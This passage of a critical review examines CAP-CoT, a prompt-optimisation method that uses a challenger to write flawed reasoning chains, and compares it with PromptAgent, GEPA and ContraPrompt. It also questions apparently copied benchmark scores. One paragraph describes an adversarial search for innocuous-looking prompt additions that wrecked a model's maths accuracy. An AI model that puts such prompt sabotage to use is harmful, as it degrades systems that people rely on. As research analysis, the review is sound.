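More capable models were not better at continuing flawed reasoning. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a student's flawed work without correcting it, it reached the right answer 70.4% of the time and the student's answer 21.6%. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b reached the student's answer in up to 61.7% of cases.

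### Learning to make a particular mistake

Education researchers have studied deliberate mistakes to create simulated students, which can help train teachers and test tutoring software. Earlier work reviewed in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that models could write mathematically valid wrong options for multiple-choice tests but often failed to anticipate common student errors.

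*Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) compared how well models solve problems with how well they reproduce a specified mistake. It used multiple-choice school mathematics questions whose wrong options experts had matched to misconceptions. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions, but when given a description of a misconception, it picked the option a student with that misconception would choose 66.3% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures were 74.1% and 40.6%. Some of the gap may come from vague descriptions that fit more than one option.

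MISTAKE generates wrong reasoning and checks it by going from an answer to a misconception and back. In one example, the task is to find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The range is the largest number minus the smallest, so the right answer is 27.

1. A model proposes three wrong answers, one of which is 17.
2. A second model infers a misconception that would explain 17, namely that the range is the largest number in the list.
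3. A third model, the simulated student, receives the question and the misconception and reasons its way to an answer.
4. The system compares this answer with the one from step 1. If the student also arrives at 17, the example is cycle-consistent.

The check exposes explanations that are too vague. For the wrong answer 2, the inferred misconception was that the student does not subtract the smallest number from the largest. That description fits almost any wrong answer, and the simulated student answered 12 instead of 2.

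The main version of MISTAKE counts cycle-consistent examples double in training, counts examples that lead to a different wrong answer once, and drops examples that lead to the correct answer. Ross and Andreas trained the misconception model and the simulated student on this data, used them to generate new data, and repeated the process for four rounds. Both models started as Llama-3.1-8B, which is fairly small.

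The simulated student's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 44.4%. The other model's score for identifying misconceptions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.178 to 0.204. The wrong answers themselves improved more. Of the model's unfiltered proposals, 22.6% matched a wrong option written by an expert, compared with 37.1% of the cycle-consistent answers. Filtering also raised GPT-4.1's share of matching answers from 44.7% to 49.0%, without any training.

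A challenger could use the same check, which CAP-CoT lacks. It would describe the flaw it had planted, and a fresh copy of the model would apply that flaw to the question. If the copy reached a different answer from the challenger's, the description would not explain the error. The fudged spoon problem would probably fail this check, because no describable misconception leads from 10 to 4. The check would not fully replace an answer key, since MISTAKE uses the correct answer to discard examples that turn out right.

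Newer models can be very good at making a mistake when told exactly which one to make. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions about short Python programs, covering 30 misconceptions. One program checks whether a list has any elements and whether the first is 1. Python skips the second check when the list is empty, but a beginner may think both checks always run and expect an error message. The models had to choose the beginner's answer.

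Claude Opus 5 wrote the requested wrong reasoning on 96.7% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol on 95.0%. Qwen3-coder:30b, a model specialised for programming, did so on only 45.0% and gave the correct answer on 53.3%. Its reasoning would start from the misconception and then turn into an ordinary attempt to solve the question. The general-purpose Qwen3:30b reached 86.7%, so small size does not explain the failure. Yeltekin and Bauer attribute it to training on large amounts of correct code.

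Choosing a wrong option from a list is much easier than writing a chain that leads to it, so these scores don't show that the best models would be equally good challengers. They also contrast with Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to repair flawed work. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also gave different instructions. Yeltekin and Bauer named the misconception, while Ikram and colleagues left the model to infer it from the student's working. If naming the mistake helps, CAP-CoT's challenger should do better in later cycles, when its strategy slot holds a specific instruction instead of a broad family.

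### Holding on to a mistake

Writing a mistaken explanation is easier than sticking to it. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had seven models play a student who had given a wrong answer and then received a teacher's feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception, and generic feedback only stated that the answer was wrong. A student who really held the misconception should mainly change the answer after targeted feedback. The Selective Flip Score measures this:

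SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score near 0 means the content of the feedback made almost no difference. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched in 96%, 94% and 93% of cases, for a score of 0.02. None of the seven models scored above 0.14 on either dataset, and better solvers tended to score lower.

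In one case, the simulated student answered 13 to the problem |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value cannot be negative. The misaligned feedback discussed how to treat the terms inside the bars, but the model, as the student, replied that it had forgotten that absolute values are never negative. It had solved the problem again and presented the result as a response to the teacher.

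The models knew the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made it harder to stay in character. But when Do and colleagues asked them to explain the wrong answer before receiving feedback, several models, particularly stronger ones, wrote coherent reasoning that matched the misconception. They still abandoned it once they received the feedback. This matters little for CAP-CoT, whose challenger writes a single chain and never has to defend it, but it could be a serious weakness in a challenger that argues with the solver over several turns.

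Training can make simulated students more consistent. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples in which the student changed its answer after targeted feedback and otherwise kept it or expressed doubt. The score rose by 0.09 to 0.555, depending on the model and the dataset.

Training a model to make mistakes can also make it a worse solver. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated linear equations with correct and flawed step-by-step solutions. The flawed solutions used misconceptions such as expanding b(cx + d) as bcx + d, which multiplies only the first term by b. Three small models trained on a single misconception began to use it on equations where it did not apply, and solved fewer of them correctly. Mixing in correct solutions, even a quarter as many as the flawed ones, largely prevented this.

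Training on ten misconceptions at once did no such harm. With enough examples, the models learned to reproduce the errors, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on many kinds of error helped the models tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. The training data had to include the written steps. When it contained only wrong final answers, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, regardless of the number of examples.

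CAP-CoT avoids this danger because it doesn't change the model's weights. The danger remains when a system trains one model as both challenger and solver, and these results suggest that such a system should vary the errors and keep correct solutions in the training data.

### What a useful flawed chain needs

Above all, a flawed chain must actually be wrong to be useful. If there is an answer key, a program can check the chain's final answer against it. If not, a designer could compare that answer with the majority answer from many of the solver's chains, although the majority can be wrong too. Some systems that train checkers also automatically test whether a planted error affects the result.

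Each step in the chain also has to look reasonable to someone who has just read the one before. A judge model can rate this, but a highly rated chain may still not lead to the intended answer. Far more of the chains that Ikram and colleagues collected looked realistic than led to that answer.

The wrong reasoning should contain one error that can be located. Editing a correct chain makes this easy, because the error is at the first altered step. When the model writes a chain from scratch, someone has to find the error, and a fudged ending can hide that all the earlier reasoning was sound.

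The hardest requirement is that the error be close to one the solver might make. A mistake typical of seventh-graders may meet every other requirement and still be useless to a solver that never makes it. However, Chen and colleagues note that a flawed chain too similar to the solver's own fails to expose a new weakness. Sampling the solver many times would directly test whether it ever makes a given mistake. In CAP-CoT, the feedback agent makes this judgement instead, by reading the solver's chain and choosing the challenger's next strategy.

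## How feedback rewrites both the solver's and the challenger's prompts

In CAP-CoT, an editing procedure turns the feedback agent's advice into standing instructions and puts them into the solver's and the challenger's prompts for the next cycle. The solver never reads the challenger's chain, so the system does not directly test whether a flawed chain would mislead the solver.

### The cycle as an algorithm

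The solver's prompt starts with four fixed instructions: identify the question and its constraints, give a premise and a conclusion for each step, check each step before moving on, and finish with a clear answer. Below them is a section for guidelines, which is empty in the first cycle. The challenger's prompt starts with an error type from the short list. Each cycle then works as follows:

1. The solver writes a chain for question Q: C_S = G(P_S + Q).
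2. The challenger writes a flawed chain for the same question: C_C = G(P_C + Q).
3. The feedback agent reads the question, both prompts and both chains, and writes advice for the solver, F_S, and for the challenger, F_C: (F_S, F_C) = G(P_F, Q, P_S + C_S, P_C + C_C).
4. The editing procedure, called SFPR (structured feedback prompt refinement), updates the solver's prompt: P_S ← SFPR(P_S, F_S).
5. The same procedure updates the challenger's prompt: P_C ← SFPR(P_C, F_C).
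6. The system returns to step 1 with the new prompts. After three cycles, it keeps only P_S and answers with a single call to the solver.

P_F is the feedback agent's prompt. The shared model, G, writes all the text in the loop except the questions and the starting prompts.

Chen and colleagues fixed the number of cycles in advance to avoid choosing a stopping point based on test results. They also mention that the feedback agent could refine its own prompt using its record of the latest round, but give no example.

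The equations describe the cycle for one question. The paper doesn't specify which questions the cycle runs on or whether each gets its own refined prompt. If the system reuses a prompt only for the question that produced it, the final answer is closer to a revised attempt. If it uses one prompt for many questions, the new instructions have to work on problems the feedback agent has never seen.

### How the feedback agent compares two chains

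Two solutions to the same problem rarely have the same number of lines, so comparing them line by line would often pair unrelated steps. The feedback agent therefore first splits each chain into units, each with a premise, an operation and a conclusion. In the problem about Roger's tennis balls, one unit would have the premise that he buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, the operation of multiplying, and the conclusion that he has 6 new balls.

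The agent then pairs units that do the same job, such as stating the permitted values, transforming an equation, producing candidate answers, checking constraints, retrieving evidence or choosing the final answer. It records any unit without a partner as a missing, redundant or alternative step.

Each finding becomes an entry with four fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Chain | The solver's or the challenger's |
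| Step | The number of the step |
| Issue type | For example, a missing assumption, an incorrect inference or an unclear step |
| Suggestion | A short fix that the role can act on |

The example prompt in the paper's appendix is much less specific than this description. It has the agent identify the flaw in the challenger's chain, judge whether the solver's chain would withstand that kind of flaw, write a principle for the solver and choose the challenger's next strategy. It doesn't mention units, pairing or step numbers. The experiments may have used a fuller prompt, but copying the printed one could produce general comments instead of a step-by-step comparison.

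### From a comment to a standing instruction

SFPR edits a prompt in four stages:

1. **Filter.** It keeps only entries that identify a weakness in logic or procedure and give explicit evidence for it.
2. **Abstract.** It rewrites each comment about one problem as an instruction that could apply to others.
3. **Merge.** It combines instructions with similar meanings and keeps the most general version.
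4. **Append.** It adds at most K instructions to the prompt. Chen and colleagues fixed K before the experiments but don't report its value.

These stages are described as deterministic, but no simple program can judge whether a comment is well supported or turn the comment into a general rule. A language model presumably does both, and it can make mistakes.

Two safeguards are meant to limit the damage from a poor challenger. The first allows only general principles to change the solver's prompt. If the challenger wrote that Roger had a million tennis balls, no useful principle would follow, so the solver's prompt should not change. The second bases changes to the challenger's prompt on weak points in the solver's chain, not only on the challenger's final answer. Neither safeguard checks whether a new instruction is true or helps the solver.

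### The square-root example

The paper's example of a corrected answer is the equation √(x − 1) = x − 3, to be solved over the real numbers. Squaring both sides removes the root but can add a false solution, because 1 and −1 have the same square. The solver's first chain went like this:

1. Both x − 1 and x − 3 must be at least 0, so x ≥ 3.
2. Squaring both sides gives x − 1 = x² − 6x + 9.
3. This rearranges to x² − 7x + 10 = 0, or (x − 5)(x − 2) = 0.
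4. The candidates are 2 and 5.
5. The answer is 2 and 5.

When x is 2, the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is −1, so only 5 is a solution. The solver had worked out in line 1 that x must be at least 3 but did not use this.

The challenger's strategy was a jump. Its chain squared both sides, factorised the result and answered 2 and 5, without ever working out which values were permitted. Paired by function, the two chains look like this:

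| Function | Solver | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Set out permitted values | x ≥ 3 | Missing |
| Transform the equation | Squares and factorises | Squares and factorises |
| Produce candidates | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Check candidates | Missing | Missing |
| Choose the answer | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |

The feedback agent pointed to lines 4 and 5 of the solver's chain, which kept both candidates without applying x ≥ 3. It suggested checking every candidate against the constraint and then substituting it into the equation. It also noted that the challenger's chain made the extra root look legitimate by leaving out the permitted values.

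Chen and colleagues use the same mistake to illustrate the abstraction stage, which turns a comment that step 4 keeps x = 2 into an instruction to "verify each candidate against the original constraints" after any transformation that can add false solutions. In its next attempt, the solver discarded x = 2, substituted 5 into the equation, found that both sides equalled 2, and answered 5.

The solver and the challenger began with the same wrong answer, so the feedback agent had no correct answer to compare against. Their chains differ only in the first row, where the solver did better. Both omit the step that would have corrected the answer, so comparing them could not reveal the omission. The agent could find the mistake from the solver's chain alone, because line 5 contradicts line 1, so a critic with no challenger could have found it too. The challenger may still have helped by drawing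 attention to skipped checks.

The solver answered the questions about average speed and florps correctly from the start, so none of the paper's three examples shows a solver correcting its answer after a comparison of sound and flawed reasoning.

### Learning from real failures

Other prompt optimisers use no challenger and learn from the solver's own mistakes on questions with known answers. *PromptAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran a solver on batches of five training questions, drawing new batches until at least one answer was wrong. It then showed a stronger model, GPT-4, each failed question with the solver's response and the correct answer. GPT-4 explained why the current prompt had led to each error and wrote a new prompt based on its explanations and the earlier versions.

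PromptAgent scores every new prompt on held-out questions and arranges the prompts in a tree, where each branch is an edit. To decide which branch to follow, it picks the edit with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s′))

Here s is the current prompt, a is an edit and s′ is the prompt it produces. Q is the average total score along paths that begin with that edit, N is the number of visits to a prompt, and PromptAgent sets c to 2.5. The first term is larger for edits that have led to good prompts, and the second is larger for edits that the search has rarely tried. PromptAgent can therefore abandon a bad edit and return to an older prompt, whereas CAP-CoT always builds on its latest prompt.

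A solver can also learn from correct labels what it could not work out by reasoning. For finding disease names in medical text, PromptAgent's final prompt included notes that a "locus" is a place in the genome, not a disease, and that inheritance patterns should be left out. The score rose from 0.521 to 0.645 on a scale from 0 to 1. A challenger that never sees the labels cannot discover such conventions.

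Chen and colleagues contrast CAP-CoT with PromptAgent, whose feedback signal they describe as scalar correctness or externally specified error categories. This understates PromptAgent's feedback, because its feedback model reads the solver's full response to each failed question. The actual difference is that PromptAgent uses the solver's own mistakes, which it identifies by checking against the answer key.

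GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a more recent optimiser that other researchers now commonly use as a baseline. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, keep a pool of prompts and repeatedly try to improve one of them:

1. GEPA runs the chosen prompt on a small batch of training questions.
2. An evaluator returns a score for each answer and, where possible, an explanation, such as an error message from a program that failed to run.
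3. A language model reads the prompt, the solver's reasoning, the scores and the explanations, and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it unless the score rises.
5. If the prompt survives, GEPA scores it on a separate set of questions and adds it to the pool.

GEPA chooses the next prompt to improve from those that score best on at least one question in the separate set, excluding any that another prompt matches or beats on every question. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still be chosen if it handles a few unusual questions well. On four tasks with a small model, Qwen3 8B, this rule raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the prompt with the best average.

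PromptAgent and GEPA both have difficulty when the solver makes no mistakes. PromptAgent has to keep drawing batches until one contains a mistake, and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) identifies the resources GEPA uses to evaluate all-correct batches as a weakness. The strongest argument for a challenger is that it supplies an error to discuss even when the solver has made none, although the challenger's error is not evidence that the solver would ever make the same one.

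*ContraPrompt* (Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi, 2026) falls between the two approaches. It let a solver try each training question up to three times, with feedback after each failure. Depending on the benchmark, 20% to 37% of first failures improved on a retry. A stronger model then compared the failed reasoning chain with the better one and wrote a rule about what had changed.

Removing this comparison lowered scores by an average of 16% in relative terms. Showing the model only the two final answers was no better than removing the comparison. This supports CAP-CoT's decision to compare whole chains. But ContraPrompt always has a better chain to learn from, which CAP-CoT lacked in the square-root example. The solver had also seen feedback before its retry, so its reasoning was not the only difference between the attempts.

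| Method | Source of wrong reasoning | Uses correct answers? | Test of a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP-CoT | Challenger, plus any mistakes by the solver | No | None based on accuracy |
| PromptAgent | Solver's failed answers | Yes | Score on held-out questions |
| GEPA | Solver's failed answers, with the evaluator's comments | Yes | Higher score on the same batch |
| ContraPrompt | Solver's failed attempt, beside a better one | Yes | Keeps the best-scoring version |

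### A critic with the solver's blind spots

If a flaw in the model causes the solver's mistake, the same flaw probably affects the feedback agent. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models each judged their own wrong answers and those of the other five. Each was more likely to accept its own errors than the others' errors, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors.

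CAP-CoT has one advantage over a model that checks its work as it goes, because its feedback agent receives the solver's chain as text from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error when it comes from outside but miss the same error in their own output. On grade-school mathematics, models used 179.5% more words that signal a correction, such as "But" and "However", when errors were presented as external.

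But a fresh reading may not be enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the pieces did not review them significantly better in a new session than in the original conversation. Two reviews by that model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while pairing one of its reviews with one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

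Using a different model for some roles would not eliminate shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives bounds on how often two models accept the same false claims. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is at most 20%, and at least 4% (20% × 20%) unless their errors tend to fall on different claims. In the paper's experiments, mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot. CAP-CoT uses one model in every role, so it lacks even this partial protection.

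### Disputes without an answer key

If the feedback agent found the challenger's argument about florps convincing, it might advise the solver to assume that two groups inside the same set overlap. The first safeguard would let this general but false advice through, and no correct answer would show that it was wrong.

Other optimisers that work without correct answers have had mixed results. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that two of them made a set of text-labelling instructions worse. The categories in that project depended on distinctions that human experts themselves had to negotiate.

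*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) had more success on reasoning puzzles. Its system compares the outputs of two prompts, judges which are better and rewrites the losing prompt. On six of nine tasks, it performed nearly as well without labels as with them. But the judge was GPT-5 and the solver was the weaker GPT-4o, so the judge could often be right where the solver was wrong. CAP-CoT's feedback agent is no stronger than its solver.

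An experiment by Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, suggests that false feedback may do less harm than expected. They optimised prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations, and deliberately put wrong answers in the feedback. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks, although the tests could have missed small effects. Leaving out the answers did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles when the system accepted each new prompt without testing it, as CAP-CoT does.

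Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the optimised prompts mostly contain general advice, such as to reason step by step, avoid concluding "unknown" or be brief enough to stay within a length limit. Some of ContraPrompt's rules are similar. For one set of factual questions, they limit the solver's answer to a name, "yes" or "no", because the scoring penalises extra words. If CAP-CoT also works mainly through general advice, how well the flawed chain is designed will make little difference.

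Edits are worth testing because some can still be disastrous. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal, using it to search for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would lower a solver's score. One of the resulting prompts mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins with ordinary instructions. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model began to copy the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. An optimiser that scored its edits would reject such a prompt, but CAP-CoT would have to recognise the danger by reading the prompt.

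Melcer and colleagues found that testing prompts on a validation set before accepting them improved results only in some settings.

### Directives that pile up

In their printed prompt, Chen and colleagues ask the feedback agent to look for weaknesses in rigour, clarity or checking even when the solver's chain is correct, so the agent is likely to add an instruction whether or not the solver needs one. If K limits each update separately, three cycles can add as many as 3K instructions. No stage removes instructions that have proved useless.

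Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *ESPO* that GEPA's prompts grow in this way. Because GEPA works from only a few errors at a time, it can add redundant or contradictory rules for errors that share a cause. On seven benchmarks, its prompts averaged 1,878 characters and 70.9% accuracy, compared with 1,004 characters and 74.7% for ESPO. ESPO groups all the training errors before proposing changes, and some of its proposals merge rules or remove those that apply too often. It then resamples the validation questions 20 times and keeps the prompt that scores highest most often, which makes the choice less likely to depend on a lucky score. All the methods started from deliberately poor prompts, so the gap may be smaller when the starting prompt already works.

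Conflicts between rules are probably a greater danger for CAP-CoT than the number of rules. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found that models failed mostly because particular pairs of instructions clashed. CAP-CoT's merging stage looks for instructions with similar meanings, so it could leave both "verify every step" and "keep the solution short" in the prompt. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested five models and found that almost no answer satisfied every rule once there were 80 of them, but three short cycles should add far fewer.

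Later instructions may also help less. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) argues that the first rules fix common errors, while later ones cover rare cases and can eventually reduce accuracy. One remedy is to show the solver only the rules that fit the question. ContraPrompt does this with a decision tree, whereas CAP-CoT gives its solver a flat list. When Rishav and colleagues replaced ContraPrompt's tree with a flat list, scores fell by an average of 6% in relative terms.

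The tone of the feedback may also matter. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni (2026) optimised prompts for legal questions with feedback from either a strict or a lenient judge. Lenient feedback gave larger and more consistent gains, and the resulting prompts transferred better to the other judge. Strict feedback produced narrow instructions suited to the strict judge. CAP-CoT's feedback agent is closer to the strict judge because it has to find flaws even in correct work.

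### A challenger that drifts

The main text of the CAP-CoT paper and its printed prompt give the challenger different aims. In the main text, Chen and colleagues describe updating the challenger based on the solver's observed weaknesses, so that the flawed chains increasingly match the solver's blind spots. In the printed prompt, they tell the feedback agent to assume that the solver will adapt and to choose a "distinct, unexplored dimension of reasoning" for the next error. The new strategy must target a potential weakness, which can be one the solver has not shown.

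After the square-root problem, a challenger that targets observed weaknesses might produce another set of unchecked candidates to test whether the new instruction covers them. A challenger that follows the printed prompt would move on to a different kind of error, perhaps a reversed inequality. This exposes the solver to more kinds of error, which could be useful in a loop of only three cycles. But the challenger may drift towards strange errors that the solver would never make, and a weakness that the first instruction failed to fix may go unnoticed.

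The two versions also treat old strategies differently. SFPR appends instructions to the challenger's prompt, so they would accumulate, whereas the printed prompt has a single slot for the next strategy. A challenger that tried to follow several strategies at once could exceed the limit of two flaws per chain that Chen and colleagues set for the first cycle.

A record of past failures could help the challenger target the solver's weaknesses. *AdaGEPA* (2026) adds such a record to GEPA, which by default shuffles its training questions regardless of where the current prompt is weak. AdaGEPA looks up earlier scores and can replace the next batch with one that targets those weaknesses, without extra model calls. CAP-CoT could not copy this directly, because without correct answers it has no scores to look up. It could instead run the solver several times on the same question and aim the challenger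 at the steps where the solver's chains disagree, although this would miss any mistake the solver makes every time.

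## What the CAP-CoT experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested CAP-CoT on six benchmarks with four models, and it scored highest in all 24 combinations. They measured the challenger's contribution on only one benchmark with one model, where it accounted for 3.4 of the 8.9 points CAP-CoT gained over ordinary step-by-step prompting.

### Benchmarks, models and rival methods

GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard tests logic and language, and MMLU-CF tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions. HotpotQA requires the solver to combine facts from several passages, and LongBench requires it to work with very long texts. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Qwen-turbo from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-V3. In each test, one model played all three roles for three cycles, and the scores are averages of three runs.

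Chen and colleagues compared CAP-CoT with thirteen other methods. Some, such as contrastive prompting and PromptAgent, change only the prompt. Others use more computation on every question, and the strongest of these was Atom of Thoughts. In *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Teng, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model break a problem into subquestions, solve those that don't depend on the others, and rewrite the rest as a simpler question with the same answer.

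The table gives average scores over the six benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-turbo | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompting | 73.6 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| PromptAgent | 75.4 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| Self-consistency, five chains | 75.5 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Contrastive prompting | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| Atom of Thoughts | 80.8 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
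| CAP-CoT | 82.7 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, CAP-CoT gained most over ordinary prompting on HotpotQA (15.9 points) and least on MMLU-CF (2.9 points). Its average lead over Atom of Thoughts was just under 2 points with every model. Teng and colleagues also reported a version of Atom of Thoughts that uses more computation, picking the best of three runs, and averages 81.4% with GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues left that version out of their comparison.

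Some of CAP-CoT's leads are too small to mean much. With DeepSeek-V3 on MMLU-CF, CAP-CoT scored 72.2%, and Tree of Thoughts, which searches over branching lines of reasoning, scored 72.0%. Chen and colleagues don't state how many questions they used. Even with 1,000 questions, each score would have a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

### Scores that match an earlier paper

For GPT-4o-mini, all 42 scores listed for seven of the thirteen rival methods match, to the decimal, those that Teng and colleagues published 14 months earlier. Chen and colleagues almost certainly took them from that paper instead of running the methods again. This is common, but the comparison is fair only if the new method is tested on the same questions and scored the same way.

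It isn't clear that CAP-CoT was tested on the same questions that Teng and colleagues used. They used only the MATH problems with numerical answers, only the multiple-choice parts of BIG-Bench Hard, and 400 questions from two parts of LongBench. For most benchmarks, they took the first 1,000 test questions. Chen and colleagues mention none of these restrictions.

The scoring may differ too. For HotpotQA and LongBench, Teng and colleagues reported F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. If the key is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, France", the F1 score is about 0.67, while exact-match scoring gives 0. Chen and colleagues call all their scores "standard accuracy". *Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with CAP-CoT. It reports the same GPT-4o-mini scores for ordinary prompting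 and self-consistency but labels them as exact matches.

The choice of scoring method can change a result by more than the difference between the methods being tested. In one of Teng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 77.2% on HotpotQA, but 88.3% of its answers at least partly overlapped with the answer key. CAP-CoT's lead over Atom of Thoughts on that benchmark was 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues understated that lead if they scored CAP-CoT by exact match and overstated it if they scored more loosely.

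The results for different models are also suspiciously alike. Under ordinary prompting, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 score within 0.6 points of each other on every benchmark, although three different companies built them. Under contrastive prompting, Qwen-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 have identical scores on five of the six benchmarks. These identical scores are probably a copying error, because the average printed for DeepSeek-V3 matches Qwen-turbo's scores and not the ones listed for DeepSeek-V3. I would not count the four models as four independent confirmations.

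### What the challenger added on MATH

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each part of CAP-CoT using GPT-4o-mini on the MATH benchmark, averaging over five runs. The first row of the table below comes from their main comparison, and the others from this test.

| Version | Accuracy | Added | Mean variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 78.3% | | |
| CAP-CoT's solver alone | 82.5% | 4.2 | 4.15 |
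| Solver and feedback agent | 83.8% | 1.3 | 3.80 |
| Solver, feedback agent and challenger | 87.2% | 3.4 | 2.62 |

The loop added 4.7 points of the 8.9-point gain. The other 4.2 points were present before the loop began and apparently came from the solver's starting prompt, whose four instructions anyone could put before a question. Some of those 4.2 points may also reflect different test questions, because 78.3% is one of the scores that match Teng and colleagues' paper.

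With its starting prompt alone, CAP-CoT's solver beat self-consistency (81.8%), PromptAgent (80.6%) and contrastive prompting (80.1%) on MATH. Those methods might also have improved with the four instructions in that prompt, so the comparison would have been fairer if every method had used it.

The 3.4-point gain from the challenger is the paper's best evidence that flawed chains help. It is larger than the gain from the feedback agent without a challenger, and random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it, because the full system's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.29 points over three runs in a related test.

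But the challenger also gives the feedback agent a second chain to read, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether a second honest chain would have been just as useful. Two honest attempts at the square-root problem, for example, could disagree about whether 2 is a solution, and that disagreement would point to the missing check.

The feedback prompt must also have changed, because the agent's first task in the printed version is to dissect the challenger's chain. Chen and colleagues don't print the prompt they used without a challenger, and weaker instructions in it could account for part of the gap. They also don't state whether the version without a challenger ran for three cycles.

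### More cycles and fewer kinds of error

Accuracy rose from the first cycle to the fifth on every benchmark and with every model, mostly in the second and third cycles. Chen and colleagues' graph starts after the first complete cycle, so it doesn't show how much that cycle contributed. They say they fixed the number of cycles in advance, but they also cite this graph to justify using three. Unless the graph came from questions outside the test set, which they don't mention, the test results influenced the choice.

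The later gains may come from the challenger adapting, since it first receives a tailored strategy in the second cycle. But each cycle also adds instructions to the solver's prompt, and this simpler explanation fits the gains equally well. Telling the two apart would require keeping the challenger on its first strategy while the rest of the loop continues.

Such a steady rise is unusual for this kind of method. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompt Optimization via Adversarial Learning*, accuracy on one dataset collapsed after the third round. *STEVE* (2026), a paper on stabilising prompt optimisers, reports that accuracy also fell after several rounds of optimising only on hard examples, as the prompts overfitted to them.

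Another test restricted the challenger to a single family of errors for the first one or two cycles. The final accuracy hardly changed:

| Starting errors | MATH | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 86.8% | 95.9% | 87.4% |
| Confusion only | 86.5% | 96.0% | 87.2% |
| Fuzzy only | 86.6% | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| Wrapper only | 86.9% | 95.8% | 87.6% |
| All four | 87.2% | 96.1% | 87.9% |

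Chen and colleagues conclude that the starting list only initiates the loop and that the later, tailored errors account for most of the improvement. But the results would be similar if the content of the flawed chain hardly mattered. A challenger that began with vague wording did about as well as the others, although vague wording is not an obvious cause of wrong answers to competition problems. If the restriction lasted two cycles, only one cycle was left for tailored errors.

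### Stability

Chen and colleagues present CAP-CoT as a way to make a solver more stable as well as more accurate. In a test of the method's components, mean variation fell from 4.15 to 2.62, and about three quarters of that reduction came with the challenger. However, they don't define mean variation, and their other results are hard to reconcile with these.

In a separate test on MATH, Chen and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The accuracy of Atom of Thoughts, contrastive prompting and a debate system varied increasingly as the temperature rose. CAP-CoT's accuracy varied about as much after one cycle, but after three its mean variation was below 1.0. The earlier figure of 2.62 is apparently for the same system, benchmark and number of cycles. One figure might describe the spread at a single temperature and the other an average over all of them, but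 Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Both figures seem to describe variation in the overall score, which can hide a lot of instability in individual answers. If a solver gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of two runs, its accuracy hasn't varied, yet as many as 40 questions could have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Chen and colleagues set out to fix inconsistent answers to the same question, and to measure that they would have had to compare the answers to each question across runs.

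CAP-CoT also claims in its abstract to improve robustness to prompt perturbations. Its stability tests vary the temperature and repeat runs, but none rewords a question, reorders its premises or adds an irrelevant fact. The introduction mentions reordered premises and irrelevant facts as known weaknesses of step-by-step solvers, so it is odd that the experiments didn't test them.

### The questions behind the prompts

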